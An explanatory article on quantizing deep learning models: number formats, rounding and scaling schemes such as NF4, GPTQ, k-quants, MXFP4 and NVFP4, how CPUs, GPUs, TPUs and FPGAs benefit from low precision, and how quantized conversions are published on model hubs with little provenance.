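# Low-precision quantization of deep learning models on CPUs, GPUs, TPUs and FPGAs, and its neglected security risks

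## What quantization does to a trained network

Quantization shrinks a trained neural network by storing its numbers, and sometimes computing with them, in fewer bits. Numbers that took 16 or 32 bits each during training take 8 or 4 afterwards. The smaller network needs less memory, usually runs faster and behaves almost like the original. The remaining differences in behavior matter for security as well as for engineering, because developers often test one version of a model while the public runs another.

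A network's *weights* are the numbers it learned in training, and even a modest language model has several billion of them. *Activations* are the intermediate numbers that each layer computes from the current input and passes to the next layer, so they change with each input while the weights stay fixed. *Inference* means running the trained network on new inputs, and most of that work is multiplying activations by weights and adding the products.

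Quantization keeps every weight but stores it at lower precision. Pruning, another way to shrink a network, sets some weights to zero. Distillation trains a smaller network to imitate the original.

### Floating-point and integer storage

A floating-point number works like scientific notation in base two, with one bit for the sign, several for the exponent and the rest for the fraction. The number of exponent bits determines the range of sizes a format can represent, and the number of fraction bits determines its precision within that range. FP32, the traditional choice for training, has 8 exponent bits and 23 fraction bits, while FP16 has 5 and 10. BF16 has 8 and 7, which makes it the upper half of an FP32 number, as Vasilev notes in *Golden Ruler* (2026), a catalogue of number formats. It therefore covers the same range as FP32 with far less precision. A "full-precision model" is the network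 before quantization, in whichever of these formats its makers released it.

INT8 can represent 256 evenly spaced whole numbers, from −128 to 127, and a 4-bit integer can represent only 16. Most weights are small fractions, so storing them as integers requires a conversion factor, called the *scale*.

### Rounding to a grid

The simplest scheme, symmetric quantization, divides each weight w by a scale s and rounds to the nearest whole number:

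code = round(w / s)

restored weight = s × code

The quantized model contains the codes and the scale. The original weight is gone, and the restored weight stands in for it.

Suppose a layer has the weights 0.62, −0.28, 0.09 and −1.40, and we quantize them to four-bit codes from −7 to 7, leaving the sixteenth code, −8, unused. Matching the largest absolute weight to the largest code gives s = 1.40 / 7 = 0.2.

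| Weight | w / s | Code | Restored weight | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.62 | 3.1 | 3 | 0.6 | 0.02 |
| −0.28 | −1.4 | −1 | −0.2 | −0.08 |
| 0.09 | 0.45 | 0 | 0 | 0.09 |
| −1.40 | −7 | −7 | −1.4 | 0 |

No error here exceeds half a step, or 0.1. *A White Paper on Neural Network Quantization* (Nagel, Amjad and colleagues, 2021), a guide from the chipmaker Qualcomm, gives the same bound, s/2, for any value inside the range of the codes. An error of half a step is small relative to a weight of 1.40, but it was enough to round the weight of 0.09 to zero.

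A smaller scale makes the steps finer but narrows the range of values the codes can represent. With s = 0.1, the three smaller weights come back with errors of 0.02 or less, but the codes only cover −0.7 to 0.7, so −1.40 is cut off at −0.7, which engineers call *clipping*. Choosing a scale mostly means balancing rounding error against clipping error, and converters (the people, companies or tools that turn a full-precision model into a quantized one) make that choice differently.

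Symmetric codes also suit some data badly. Activations often lie mostly on one side of zero, which leaves many of the codes on the other side idle. Asymmetric quantization adds a *zero-point* z, the code that stands for zero:

code = round(x / s) + z

restored value = s × (code − z)

With a scale of s = 0.2 and a zero-point of z = 2, the sixteen codes from 0 to 15 exactly cover the range from −0.4 to 2.6. A symmetric grid from −7 to 7 would need steps of about 0.37 to cover the same range. Since z is a whole number, the grid represents zero exactly. Nagel and colleagues consider this important because networks routinely pad their inputs with zeros.

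Quantization schemes also differ in how many numbers share a scale. One scale can serve a whole *tensor* (an array of numbers, such as a layer's weight matrix), a single *channel* (one row or column of the matrix), or a short *block* of consecutive values. With smaller groups, a large value makes the rounding coarser for fewer other values. If −1.40 were in a different block from the other three weights, their scale would fall to 0.62 / 7, about 0.089, and they would come back as 0.62, −0.27 and 0.09. Smaller groups also mean more scales to store.

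This choice has serious consequences for large language models. *LLM.int8()* (Dettmers, Lewis and colleagues, 2022) measured perplexity, a score for how badly a model predicts text, on a model with 13 billion weights. The model scored 12.45 in 32-bit arithmetic and 19.08 with weights and activations in INT8 and one scale per tensor, which was worse than a model half its size quantized the same way. Using separate scales for each row of activations and each column of weights lowered the score only to 16.48. The remaining damage came from a few activation channels with very large values, no more than seven in models up to this size. The LLM.int8() method keeps those channels in 16 bits and multiplies everything else, over 99.9% of the values, in INT8, which brought the score back to 12.45.

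### Choosing what to round, and when

LLM.int8() rounds activations as well as weights. Many popular formats are *weight-only*: the chip reads the small codes from memory, restores the weights to 16 bits and then multiplies as it would have done before. *Weight-and-activation* quantization multiplies the codes themselves. If one scale covers the weights in a sum and another covers the activations, both come outside it:

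Σ (weight × activation) ≈ s_w × s_x × Σ (weight code × activation code)

The chip can therefore do the long sum in whole numbers, usually with a 32-bit running total to avoid overflow, and apply the scales once at the end. Researchers write W4A16 for 4-bit weights with 16-bit activations, and W4A4 when both are 4-bit. Activations are harder to quantize because whoever converts the model can inspect every weight in advance but can only estimate the activations that future inputs will produce.

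The timing of the rounding also matters. *Post-training quantization* rounds a finished model, using little or no data and no further training. *Quantization-aware training* exposes the network to rounding during training. *A Target-Centric Survey of Quantization-Aware Training* (Song, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual mechanism. The training program keeps a full-precision master copy of the weights. On each forward pass, it computes rounded versions of these weights and converts them back to the original scale, so the network's output includes the effect of rounding. It applies corrections to the master copy because an adjustment of 0.001 would disappear on a grid with steps of 0.2.

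The derivative of a rounding function is zero almost everywhere, so it gives the training program no direction for adjusting the weights. The common workaround, the *straight-through estimator*, computes the adjustments as if rounding had changed nothing, except for values that the grid has clipped. This method is crude, but it works well enough to have become standard.

According to Nagel and colleagues, post-training quantization is usually enough for 8 bits, while quantization-aware training makes lower precisions usable but requires training data and more computing time. Someone who has only downloaded a model will normally choose post-training quantization. The two methods have become less distinct, because newer post-training methods use the straight-through estimator to tune their scales, according to the survey *Low-bit Model Quantization for Deep Neural Networks* (2025).

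### Direct rounding, calibration and search

Some post-training formats compute each scale by a fixed formula, typically from the largest value in the group, and then round immediately. LLM.int8() and NF4 both work this way. NF4 is the 4-bit format that Dettmers, Pagnoni and colleagues introduced in *QLoRA* (2023). It divides each block of 64 weights by the block's largest magnitude and rounds the results to sixteen fixed levels between −1 and 1. Trained weights tend to follow a bell curve around zero, so NF4 puts its levels close together there and further apart at the extremes. The gap just above zero is 0.08, and the last gap before 1 is 0.28. NF4 quantizes only the weights, and the computation happens in BF16.

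Other methods round weights according to how the model uses them. They need *calibration data*, sample inputs that the converter runs through the model to record the activations each layer receives. A few hundred text sequences are typical, according to *Activation Sensitivity as a Unifying Principle for Post-Training Quantization* (2026). GPTQ, one of the best-known methods, uses the samples to preserve each layer's output. It rounds a weight matrix one column at a time and, after each column, adjusts the remaining columns to compensate for the error so far. It may round a weight to a code that is not the nearest one if this keeps the layer's output closer to the original. AWQ identifies the channels with the largest activations and enlarges their weights before rounding, so that the errors there are proportionally smaller.

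The k-quants are the most popular family of quantization formats in GGUF, the single-file model format of llama.cpp, a widely used program for running language models on ordinary computers. Their quantization algorithm searches for good scales and does not require calibration data. In *Mind the Gap*, Egashira, Staab and colleagues (2025) published what they believe is the first formal description of this algorithm outside its source code.

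In Q4_K, the 4-bit member of the family, the quantizer works on superblocks of 256 weights, each containing eight blocks of 32. Every block has a scale and an offset:

restored weight = scale × code + offset

The quantizer first spreads the codes, which run from 0 to 15, evenly between the block's smallest and largest weights. If the four weights of the earlier example made up a block, the range from −1.40 to 0.62 would give a step of 2.02 / 15, about 0.135, and the codes 15, 8, 11 and 0. The quantizer then holds the codes fixed and uses least-squares regression to find the scale and offset that best fit the original weights. Counting all four weights equally, the step stays at 0.135 and the offset moves from −1.40 to −1.387. This lowers the total squared error from 0.0019 to 0.0012, although the largest weight is no longer reproduced exactly.

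The quantizer repeats this process with slightly different starting step sizes, dividing the range by 14.0, 14.1 and so on up to 16.0, and keeps the scale and offset that give the lowest error. In the real algorithm, larger weights also count more toward this error. Finally, the quantizer rounds the scales and offsets to 6-bit codes to save space, then uses these coarser values to round all 256 weights again.

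Calibration data can still affect the codes through an optional *importance matrix*, which *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) describes as statistics collected by running the model over sample text. When a matrix is supplied, the search gives priority to preserving the weights that those statistics mark as important. Two people who convert the same model to Q4_K with different sample texts can therefore get different codes.

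### What "4-bit" leaves open

The newest 4-bit formats return to floating point. MXFP4, an open industry standard, and NVFP4, from the chipmaker NVIDIA, both use one bit for the sign, two for the exponent and one for the fraction, so they can represent 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6, with either sign. NVIDIA's report *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025) describes how their scales differ. MXFP4 uses one scale for each block of 32 values, and that scale must be a power of two. NVFP4 uses blocks of 16 values, each with an 8-bit floating-point scale that can fall between powers of two, and adds one 32-bit scale for the whole tensor.

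The table shows how much these details affect the same four weights. It treats the weights as a complete block and, for NVFP4, assumes that −1.40 has the largest magnitude in the tensor.

| 4-bit format | Weights per scale | Bits per weight, with block scales | 0.62, −0.28, 0.09 and −1.40 become |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even integer steps | Converter's choice | Varies | 0.60, −0.20, 0, −1.40 |
| NF4 | 64 | 4.5, or 4.13 with rounded scales | 0.617, −0.259, 0.111, −1.40 |
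| MXFP4 | 32 | 4.25 | 0.50, −0.25, 0.125, −1.50 |
| NVFP4 | 16 | 4.5 | 0.70, −0.233, 0.117, −1.40 |

MXFP4 does not reproduce even the largest weight exactly, because the ideal scale of 1.40 / 6 is not a power of two and the standard rule gives 0.25 instead. The same rule can also clip the largest weight, turning 1.9 into 1.5. Frumkin, Khodamoradi and colleagues (2026), in *MXFP4 for LLM Inference*, propose moving up to the next power of two in such cases. A model converted with their rule is still valid MXFP4 but contains different numbers.

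In experiments at the chipmaker AMD, they quantized the weights and activations of an instruction-tuned Llama model with 8 billion weights, tuning the procedure separately for each format. On GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, the BF16 original scored 85.4%, the NVFP4 version 82.7% and the MXFP4 version 79.6%. On WinoGrande, a test of common sense, MXFP4 was the better of the two 4-bit versions, at 77.0% to 75.6%. Differences of a point or two on one benchmark may be chance. But an earlier team's best published MXFP4 result for this model on GSM8K was 75.7%, almost four points below AMD's, and only the quantization procedure differed. Across six models, Frumkin and colleagues found that the choice of procedure affected accuracy at least as much as the choice between the two formats.

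A "4-bit model" is rarely 4-bit throughout. Converters commonly leave the embedding tables, which turn words into numbers, and other sensitive parts in 16 bits. In GGUF, the last letter of a label such as Q4_K_M (S, M or L) indicates how large a share of the layers gets extra bits. Even the full label doesn't always specify how many bits each tensor gets. Liu and Tsai found published Q4_K_M files whose assignment of bits to tensors matched none of llama.cpp's stock presets, and the publishers had not disclosed the assignment they used.

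## Why CPUs, GPUs, TPUs and FPGAs reward low precision

Most of the work in running a neural network is fetching the weights from memory and multiplying and adding them. Storing the weights in fewer bits reduces the amount of data fetched on every chip, but it reduces the work of arithmetic only on chips with circuits for low-precision arithmetic. Different chips support different low-precision formats.

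### Fetching weights and doing arithmetic

Fetching data from memory takes far more energy than doing arithmetic on it. According to *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (2023), reading one bit from DRAM, the main memory of most computers, takes about 5 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), while a 16-bit floating-point operation takes about 0.15. Reading a 16-bit weight therefore takes about 80 picojoules, while multiplying and adding with it takes about 0.3.

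A language model generates text one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time, and most designs use every weight for every token. For a model with 8 billion weights, reading the weights takes 0.64 joules per token, and the arithmetic takes 0.0024 joules. Storing the weights at 4.5 bits each reduces the reading energy to 0.18 joules.

Newer manufacturing has widened the gap between the energy used for arithmetic and the energy used to read memory. Lee and Bruck (2026), in *Data Gravity and the Energy Limits of Computation*, compare published measurements for the older 45 nm process and the newer 7 nm process. The energy of a 32-bit floating-point operation fell from 3.7 to 1.31 picojoules, but a 64-bit read from ordinary memory stayed at about 1,300. High-bandwidth memory, which sits beside the processor in the most powerful AI chips, needs 250 to 450 picojoules for the same read, still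 about 190 to 340 times the energy of the operation.

Low-precision weights also take less time to read from memory. At 16 bits each, 8 billion weights fill 16 GB. Two channels of fast desktop memory deliver roughly 100 GB per second, so reading all the weights once takes 0.16 seconds. A machine generating text for one user must do this for every token, so it can produce at most about 6 tokens per second, however fast its processor is. At 4.5 bits each, the weights fill 4.5 GB and the limit rises to about 22 tokens per second.

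Real speeds are lower, partly because the chip also reads the *KV cache*, the stored intermediate results for the text so far, which grows as the conversation gets longer. Some models can run faster than others of the same size because they don't use all their weights for each token. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b uses 3.6 billion of its 20.9 billion weights per token, although the whole model still has to fit in memory.

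Low precision also reduces the energy and chip area that arithmetic needs. *Architectures for the AI Era* (Jouppi, 2025), a talk by a designer of Google's TPU chips, puts the energy of an 8-bit addition at 0.03 picojoules on a 45 nm chip. According to an earlier paper on the first TPU, *In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit* (Jouppi, Young and colleagues, 2017), multiplying 8-bit integers can take a sixth of the energy and chip area needed to multiply 16-bit floating-point numbers. Adding the integers takes 1/13 of the energy and 1/38 of the area needed for floating-point addition.

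Most of the saving in area comes from having fewer single-bit products to combine. As in long multiplication, a circuit that multiplies two 8-bit numbers combines 8 × 8 = 64 of them. A floating-point multiplier adds the exponents, which takes little circuitry, and multiplies the fractions, each with an implied leading 1. FP32 has 23 fraction bits, so it needs 24 × 24 = 576 single-bit products. The usual FP8 format has three fraction bits and needs 16, and the 4-bit floating-point formats have one and need only 4. A designer can therefore fit many more low-precision multipliers into the same area, and the wires that feed them can carry more numbers at once.

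### CPUs

CPUs handle many kinds of work and devote less of their area to multipliers than AI accelerators do. When a CPU generates text for a single user, memory bandwidth is usually the limit, so a smaller model file helps even if the CPU can't do arithmetic directly in the file's format. Software can expand 4-bit codes to a wider format the CPU supports while more weights arrive from memory.

Servers have much more memory bandwidth than desktops. Intel's next large server processor, Diamond Rapids, will have 16 memory channels, each running at 12.8 billion transfers per second, according to Techzine's *Intel unveils Diamond Rapids*. At the usual 8 bytes per transfer, that is about 1.6 TB per second, enough for about 100 tokens per second from the 16 GB model and 360 from the 4.5 GB one. Intel now plans to release it in 2027, according to eWeek's *Intel's 256-Core Diamond Rapids Xeon Targets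 AMD's Venice in 2027* (2026).

Arithmetic matters more when a CPU processes a long prompt or serves many users. CPUs speed it up with *vector* instructions, which apply one operation to a row of numbers. The row has a fixed width in bits, so an instruction handles more numbers when each one uses fewer bits. According to Intel's tuning guide for AI on server processors, a 512-bit register holds 16 numbers in FP32 or 64 in INT8. But on the 2015-era Intel server processor that Jouppi and colleagues used for comparison, peak speed only doubled, from 1.3 trillion floating-point operations per second to 2.6 trillion 8-bit ones.

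Each core in recent Intel server processors also has a matrix unit, AMX, which multiplies small blocks of numbers at once. Intel lists BF16 and INT8 as AMX's formats. The current top generation, Granite Rapids, added FP16, and Diamond Rapids will add FP8, according to Phoronix's *AMX-FP8 Support Upstreamed Into LLVM For Intel Diamond Rapids*. Intel's specification for its next vector instructions, AVX10.2, also covers FP8.

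Older processors lack many of these instructions. The documentation for oneDNN, a library that many AI programs use for arithmetic on CPUs, lists the minimum instruction set for each low-precision type and warns that older platforms may not support these types (UXL Foundation's *Data Types*). A format that speeds up a new server may therefore only save memory on an old one.

### GPUs

GPUs have thousands of simple arithmetic units and much faster memory than CPUs. Since 2017, NVIDIA's data-center GPUs have had *tensor cores*, circuits that multiply small matrices in a single instruction. The first generation, Volta, used FP16. Ampere added BF16, Hopper added FP8, and Blackwell added 6-bit and 4-bit floating point.

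Halving the precision has typically doubled the speed. Each of the many processing blocks in a Blackwell GPU can perform 4,096 multiply-adds per clock cycle in FP16, 8,192 in FP8 and 16,384 in FP4 (NVIDIA, 2024). In the newest chips, the speed gap between 16 bits and 8 bits is much wider.

The table gives peak rates in quadrillions of operations per second. These are "dense" rates, which exclude the extra speed some chips gain by skipping zeros arranged in a fixed pattern.

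| GPU | 16-bit float | FP8 | 4-bit float | INT8 | Memory bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA H200 (Hopper) | about 1 | 2 | none | 2 | 4.8 TB/s |
| NVIDIA Blackwell Ultra | about 2.5 | 5 | 15 | about 0.17 | 8 TB/s |
| NVIDIA Rubin | 4 | 17.5 | 35 | 0.25 | 19.2 TB/s |
| AMD MI455X | 5 | 20.1 | 40.3 | 5 | 23.3 TB/s |

Rubin is now in full production, and AMD launched the MI455X in July 2026. The Rubin figures, except for INT8, come from NVIDIA's product page. Most of the Blackwell Ultra figures come from NVIDIA's article *Inside NVIDIA Blackwell Ultra*. The 16-bit entries for the two older GPUs assume half the FP8 rate, the ratio NVIDIA gave for both generations.

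Moving from 16-bit to 4-bit arithmetic raises the peak rate almost ninefold on NVIDIA's Rubin and about eightfold on AMD's MI455X. Advertised figures can make the gap look larger. For example, NVIDIA advertises 50 petaflops for NVFP4 inference on Rubin, rather than 35, because it counts the operations on zeros that the chip skips.

INT8, by contrast, has become slower relative to other formats on the newest GPUs. It was as fast as FP8 on the H200 and on the original Blackwell GPU, the B200. On Blackwell Ultra, it runs at about a thirtieth of the FP8 rate, as Chen (2026) calculated from NVIDIA's specifications in *Spec Sheets Are Not Kernels*. For Rubin the fraction is one seventieth, according to an earlier copy of NVIDIA's table published by Wccftech. NVIDIA's current page has no INT8 row. AMD still supports INT8, but on the MI455X it is no faster than FP16.

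Chen cites an earlier hardware analysis that found INT8 used silicon more efficiently than FP8. But area on a GPU is limited, and NVIDIA has given more of it to floating-point formats, especially NVFP4. An INT8 model made for the H200 saves just as much memory on Blackwell Ultra, but its format no longer matches the chip's fast arithmetic.

### TPUs

Google designed its first tensor processing unit, or TPU, around 8-bit integers. In 2013 its engineers estimated that if people used voice search for three minutes a day, the company would have to double its data-center capacity to run the speech-recognition networks on ordinary CPUs. Google had the chip in its data centers by 2015.

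Jouppi and colleagues describe the core of the first TPU as a grid of 256 by 256 multipliers. The chip first loads a block of 8-bit weights into the grid, one weight per multiplier. Activations then enter from the left and move one step across on each clock cycle. Each multiplier multiplies the passing activation by its weight, adds the result to a running sum and passes the sum on. The products are 16 bits wide, and the chip collects the sums in 32 bits.

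This arrangement, called a *systolic array*, saves energy because the chip reads an activation from its on-chip memory once and passes it through 256 multipliers. It also needs little control circuitry, which took up 2% of the chip. The 65,536 multipliers each did two operations per cycle at 700 million cycles per second, for a peak rate of 92 trillion operations per second. The grid accepted 16-bit numbers too, but it ran at half speed if either the weights or the activations had 16 bits and at quarter speed if both did.

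On six networks representing 95% of Google's inference work at the time, the TPU was on average 15 to 30 times faster than the CPU and GPU of the same period, but memory still limited its speed. To reach its peak rate, the chip had to perform about 1,350 multiply-adds for every byte of weights it read. Two of the networks, one for image recognition and one from the Go-playing program AlphaGo, exceeded that, at 1,750 and 2,888 operations per byte. The other four required only 64 to 200, so their speed depended on how fast the weights arrived. Jouppi and colleagues estimated that giving the TPU the GPU's faster memory would have tripled its achieved speed.

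Google switched to floating point when it designed the second TPU for training as well as inference. That chip used BF16, which needs a much smaller multiplier than FP32.

The eighth TPU generation, announced in April 2026, comes in two versions. TPU 8t, mainly for training, has native 4-bit floating point (FP4), which doubles the throughput of its matrix unit (Gupta and Mugazambi, 2026, *Inside the eighth-generation TPU*). It peaks at 12.6 quadrillion FP4 operations per second, and its memory delivers 6.5 TB per second. TPU 8i, for running finished models, peaks at 10.1 quadrillion but has faster memory, at 8.6 TB per second, and three times as much on-chip memory as 8t.

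TPU 8i seems to compute no faster below 8 bits. A full group of 1,152 chips reaches 11.6 exaFLOPS in FP8, according to heise online's *Google introduces two TPUs as alternatives to Nvidia's AI accelerators*. That is about 10.1 petaFLOPS per chip, the same as Google's FP4 figure. Four-bit weights would still halve the memory traffic. heise online also describes INT8 as one of the chip's two main formats, so a model converted to INT8 is better suited to this TPU than to Blackwell Ultra.

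### FPGAs and integer-only chips

A field-programmable gate array (FPGA) is a chip whose circuits the customer can rearrange after manufacture. CPUs, GPUs and TPUs support a fixed set of number formats, but an FPGA designer can build a multiplier for 3-bit weights and 5-bit activations if a network works well at those precisions. This multiplier combines 15 single-bit products, compared with 64 for an 8-bit multiplier, and the designer can use the saved logic to build more multipliers.

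FPGAs also contain built-in multipliers, called DSP units, which are faster than those built from general logic but have a fixed width. *Deep Learning with Limited Numerical Precision* (2015) describes a systolic array in which each position uses one DSP unit to multiply and add on every clock cycle. The array's speed depends on its clock rate and the number of DSP units on the FPGA.

Low precision can stretch the supply of multipliers, because one wide multiplier can compute two small products at once. To multiply both 5 and 3 by 7, a designer can pack them into one input as 5 × 256 + 3 = 1,283. Multiplying by 7 gives 8,981, which is 35 × 256 + 21, so the result contains both products. This works as long as the second product, here 21, stays below 256, which it always does when both factors have at most 4 bits.

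The designer can also choose the rounding rule. The 2015 array rounds at random, by adding a random number to each result and then dropping the lowest bits. A value three-tenths of the way to the next step is then rounded up about 30% of the time, so small values are preserved on average instead of always being rounded to zero. But each new format may need a new circuit design, and FPGAs usually run at lower clock speeds than chips with fixed circuits.

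Many accelerators in phones, cameras and small embedded devices only do integer arithmetic, so a network must be quantized to run on them at all. Even the scales, which are usually fractions, have to become integers. Suppose a layer's running total is 5,000 and the combined scale is 0.0072. The chip can store the scale as 472, which is about 0.0072 × 65,536. It multiplies 5,000 by 472 to get 2,360,000, then drops the lowest 16 bits. This divides by 65,536 and rounds down to 36, the same answer as 5,000 × 0.0072.

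Phones also have less memory and limited battery power. A phone with 12 GB of memory cannot hold the 16 GB version of the example model, but it can hold the 4.5 GB version. By the energy figures above, a full 15-watt-hour battery could power the weight reads for about 84,000 tokens at 16 bits per weight, or about 300,000 at 4.5 bits, if the phone did nothing else.

### When a smaller model is not faster

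The worked example assumed one user. Servers usually process many requests together, in a *batch*, and use each weight for all of them after reading it once. Reading then takes the same time as before, but the arithmetic grows with the number of requests. For each weight:

reading time = bytes per weight / memory bandwidth

arithmetic time = 2 × batch size / operations per second

Speed is limited by whichever takes longer, reading the weights or doing the arithmetic. NVIDIA's H100, a Hopper GPU, performs about 1,000 trillion 16-bit operations per second and reads 3.35 TB per second from memory. With 16-bit weights, reading and arithmetic take the same time at a batch of about 300 requests. Using 4.5-bit weights with 16-bit arithmetic shortens the reading time, which lowers that batch size to about 84. The smaller weights therefore give their full speedup below about 84 requests, a shrinking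 speedup from there to about 300, and none beyond that.

Measurements roughly agree that the speedup from low precision shrinks as batches grow. In *Twice as Fast, Until It Isn't*, Kadvani, Faujdar and Tallam (2026) collected the public timings they could verify for models with 9 to 20 billion weights. On an H100, a 4-bit version of Google's Gemma 3 12B was 1.37 times as fast as the BF16 original for one request but only 1.02 times as fast for a batch of 256. In *1-Bit Wonder* (2026), the advantage of the paper's own formats shrinks at a batch of 64 and disappears by 256. At a batch of one, a 4-bit model with 12 billion weights was only about 10% slower than a 16-bit model with 4 billion.

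Long prompts reduce the gain for the same reason. A model processes all the tokens of a prompt together, in a stage called *prefill*, so it uses each weight many times per read. In Kadvani and colleagues' data, a 4-bit version of one 14-billion-weight model was 2.12 times as fast as the BF16 version with a minimal prompt and 1.64 times as fast with a 30,720-token prompt.

Formats that quantize activations as well as weights should keep their advantage in large batches because they also speed up the arithmetic. On Hopper, FP8 arithmetic runs at twice the BF16 rate. But Kadvani and colleagues found no public test of FP8 with models of this size and batches larger than one on vLLM or SGLang, the two main open-source programs for serving language models. The case for FP8 under those conditions is therefore based on the calculations above.

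Smaller weights free memory even in large batches. The 14-billion-weight model shrank from 28 GB to 10 GB, and a server can use the freed space for KV caches, which limit how many requests it can handle at once. *Exploring the Potential of Ultra-Low-Bit Inference on LLM Accelerators* (2026) points out that batching doesn't reduce memory traffic for these caches the way it does for weights, because each request has its own cache. Some systems therefore quantize the cache as well.

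#### Unpacking costs

Halving or quartering the file rarely speeds up generation by the same factor, even for one user. Most GPUs cannot multiply a 4-bit integer by a 16-bit activation directly, according to *StreamDQ* (2026). Software has to restore each weight to 16 bits first. *Fast NF4 Dequantization Kernels for Large Language Model Inference* (2026) reports that restoring NF4 weights took 21% to 40% of the total running time of a 32-billion-weight model on NVIDIA's A100.

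The speed of a quantized model depends heavily on the *kernel*, the low-level routine that performs the multiplication. *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited* (2026) timed single-user generation on an L4, a small data-center GPU. Each token took about 62 milliseconds in BF16. The NF4 version took 59 because its software restored the weights to higher precision in one step and multiplied them in another. The AWQ version combined the steps and took 45. If the GPU had only needed to read the 4-bit weights, each token would have taken 13. ExLlamaV2, a program with kernels written for that generation of GPU, recovered most of the missing speed at the same number of bits.

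Giving each small group of weights its own scale reduces rounding error but can slow computation. *APEX4* (2026) tested 4-bit integer arithmetic for both weights and activations. In large batches on an A100, it was 1.6 to 1.9 times as fast as FP16 with one scale per channel, but less than half as fast as FP16 with separate scales for small groups. Tensor cores did the multiplying, but the GPU's ordinary cores had to apply the scales, and the A100 has few ordinary cores relative to its tensor cores. On the RTX 3090, a gaming card with a better balance between the two, the small-group version was 2.0 to 2.5 times as fast as FP16. Blackwell's tensor cores can themselves apply the block scales of formats such as NVFP4, which avoids much of this problem.

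#### Formats the chip or its software does not support

If a chip has no arithmetic for a format, the software may fall back to a wider one. Ampere GPUs such as the A100 have no FP8 arithmetic, so on them vLLM stores weights in FP8 only to save memory and multiplies in 16 bits. Kadvani and colleagues expect such a model to run about 1.5 times as fast as a BF16 model for a single user, as with other formats that use 8-bit weights and 16-bit arithmetic.

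In other cases the model does not run. Chen traced one such failure on Blackwell Ultra, involving an INT8 model with both weights and activations quantized. NVIDIA left INT8 out of the chip's new tensor-core instructions and kept only an older, slower route. NVIDIA's library of matrix routines also produces no fast INT8 kernels for the chip. vLLM's loading checks only require a GPU from 2018 or later, so vLLM downloads and loads the model, then stops with an error at the first computation. For the largest models, an operator may download hundreds of gigabytes before seeing the error.

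vLLM's own INT8 kernels also leave out the B200, although that chip runs INT8 at full speed. Chen found a setting that makes vLLM use a different kernel, compiled for whatever GPU is present, and confirmed that it worked on an older card. Its speed on Blackwell Ultra is unknown.

An operator who follows the error message's advice to switch to FP8 has to make or download another conversion of the model. The weights take up the same space as in INT8, but many of them round to different values because FP8's levels, unlike INT8's, are not evenly spaced.

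## How quantized models reach users and what is checked on the way

The company that trains a model often has no part in quantizing it. By August 2026, Hugging Face, the largest public model hub, held 28,531 GGUF conversions of Alibaba's Qwen models, of which the Qwen team had published 54. Volunteers and other companies made the rest, according to The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026), a summary of the hub's own report. Quantization can also happen on the user's computer, on a provider's servers, or when an engineer builds a model into a device.

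| Route | Who quantizes | What the user gets | Usual tests before use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-precision release | The model's maker | A file of low-bit weights | Benchmarks, often at the released precision |
| Conversion on a hub | A volunteer, a company or the hub's operator | A ready-made file | Perplexity for the format in general, often nothing for the particular file |
| Quantizing while loading | The user's own software | The full-precision file | Whatever the user tries |
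| API | The provider | Text from a remote server | Private tests by the provider |
| Device build | An engineer with a chip vendor's toolkit | An app or device | Accuracy on the intended task, speed and memory |

### Makers that release low-precision weights

OpenAI trained its gpt-oss models for use in MXFP4 and released most of their weights in that format. The larger model has about 117 billion weights. *GGUF-Metadata Prediction of Single-Sequence llama.cpp Throughput Across Three Systems* (2026) lists a GGUF version of it, packaged by the developers of llama.cpp, that takes up 63.4 GB, or about 4.3 bits per weight. GGUF supports MXFP4, so a packager can copy the rounded weights without rounding them again. OpenAI also ran its published evaluations on the MXFP4 version, so its scores apply to the weights that people download.

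Moonshot AI, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models, does something similar. Kimi K3 has about 2.8 trillion weights in 1.56 TB of files, according to CloudRift's *The State of Open Coding AI Models in July 2026* (2026). That is about 4.5 bits per weight; at 16 bits, the weights would take up 5.6 TB. For an earlier model, K2 Thinking, Moonshot used quantization-aware training and reported its benchmark results at 4-bit precision.

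Other makers release 16-bit weights first and add quantized versions later. Tencent released its Hy3 model on 2 July 2026, and official GGUF versions followed within eleven days, according to *Hugging Face Hub · Release Report* (2026). Until then, users who wanted a GGUF version had to make one or trust one made by somebody else.

### Conversions on model hubs

Georgi Gerganov released llama.cpp in March 2023 to run a language model in 4 bits on a MacBook. The first instructions included the warning "I have no idea if it works correctly," according to Willison's *ggml.ai joins Hugging Face to ensure the long-term progress of Local AI* (2026). Gerganov's company joined Hugging Face in February 2026, so the main hub for GGUF files now also employs the developers of llama.cpp, the main tool for making them.

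In May 2026, Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, counted 176,000 public GGUF models on the hub. People had added about 5,100 a month from October to February and about 9,200 a month in March and April. The AI Wire reports that the number of repositories declaring GGUF as their software library grew by 464% in seven months. That is hard to reconcile with Delangue's rates, which imply that the hub already had about 145,000 GGUF models at the start of the year. Most of the 464% probably comes from publishers starting to declare GGUF as their library.

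Quantized models make up a sizable share of the hub's more established models. *Learning From the Best* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) studied 66,909 models that were at least six months old, took up at least 300 MiB and had at least two likes. A keyword search identified 14.7% of the most-liked tenth and 31.1% of the least-liked four-fifths as quantized, or about 29% of the two groups combined. The difference between the groups was negligible when the models were ranked by downloads instead. One explanation the paper suggests is that people download quantized versions to use them but give their likes to the original.

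More than one publisher usually converts a popular model. In *EvoCache*, Wang and Buyya (2026) examined the 1,000 most-downloaded GGUF repositories in August 2026. Of the 100 most popular language models in them, 61 came from at least two independent publishers, and those 61 accounted for about three-quarters of the downloads. In 724 of the 738 cases where different publishers offered the same model in the same format, no two publishers had a file in common.

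These files differ mostly in small ways. Wang and Buyya closely compared 23 pairs whose publishers had used different calibration settings. In the typical pair, 81% of the bytes that could be lined up were the same. Still, a user who chooses "Q4_K_M" from search results also unknowingly chooses one publisher's settings.

Some converters are large operations. Unsloth, which publishes quantized models and models prepared for further training, is the third-largest source of derivative models on Hugging Face, after Qwen and Google, according to Constellation Research. AMD and NVIDIA each published more than 200 new models in 2026, partly to show off their chips. But the 198 popular GGUF repositories that Liu and Tsai examined came from 61 publishers. Only 19 of their *model cards*, the description pages that accompany models, listed the llama.cpp release used for the conversion. None fully described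 the computer and compiler settings, which is one reason outsiders struggle to rebuild the files.

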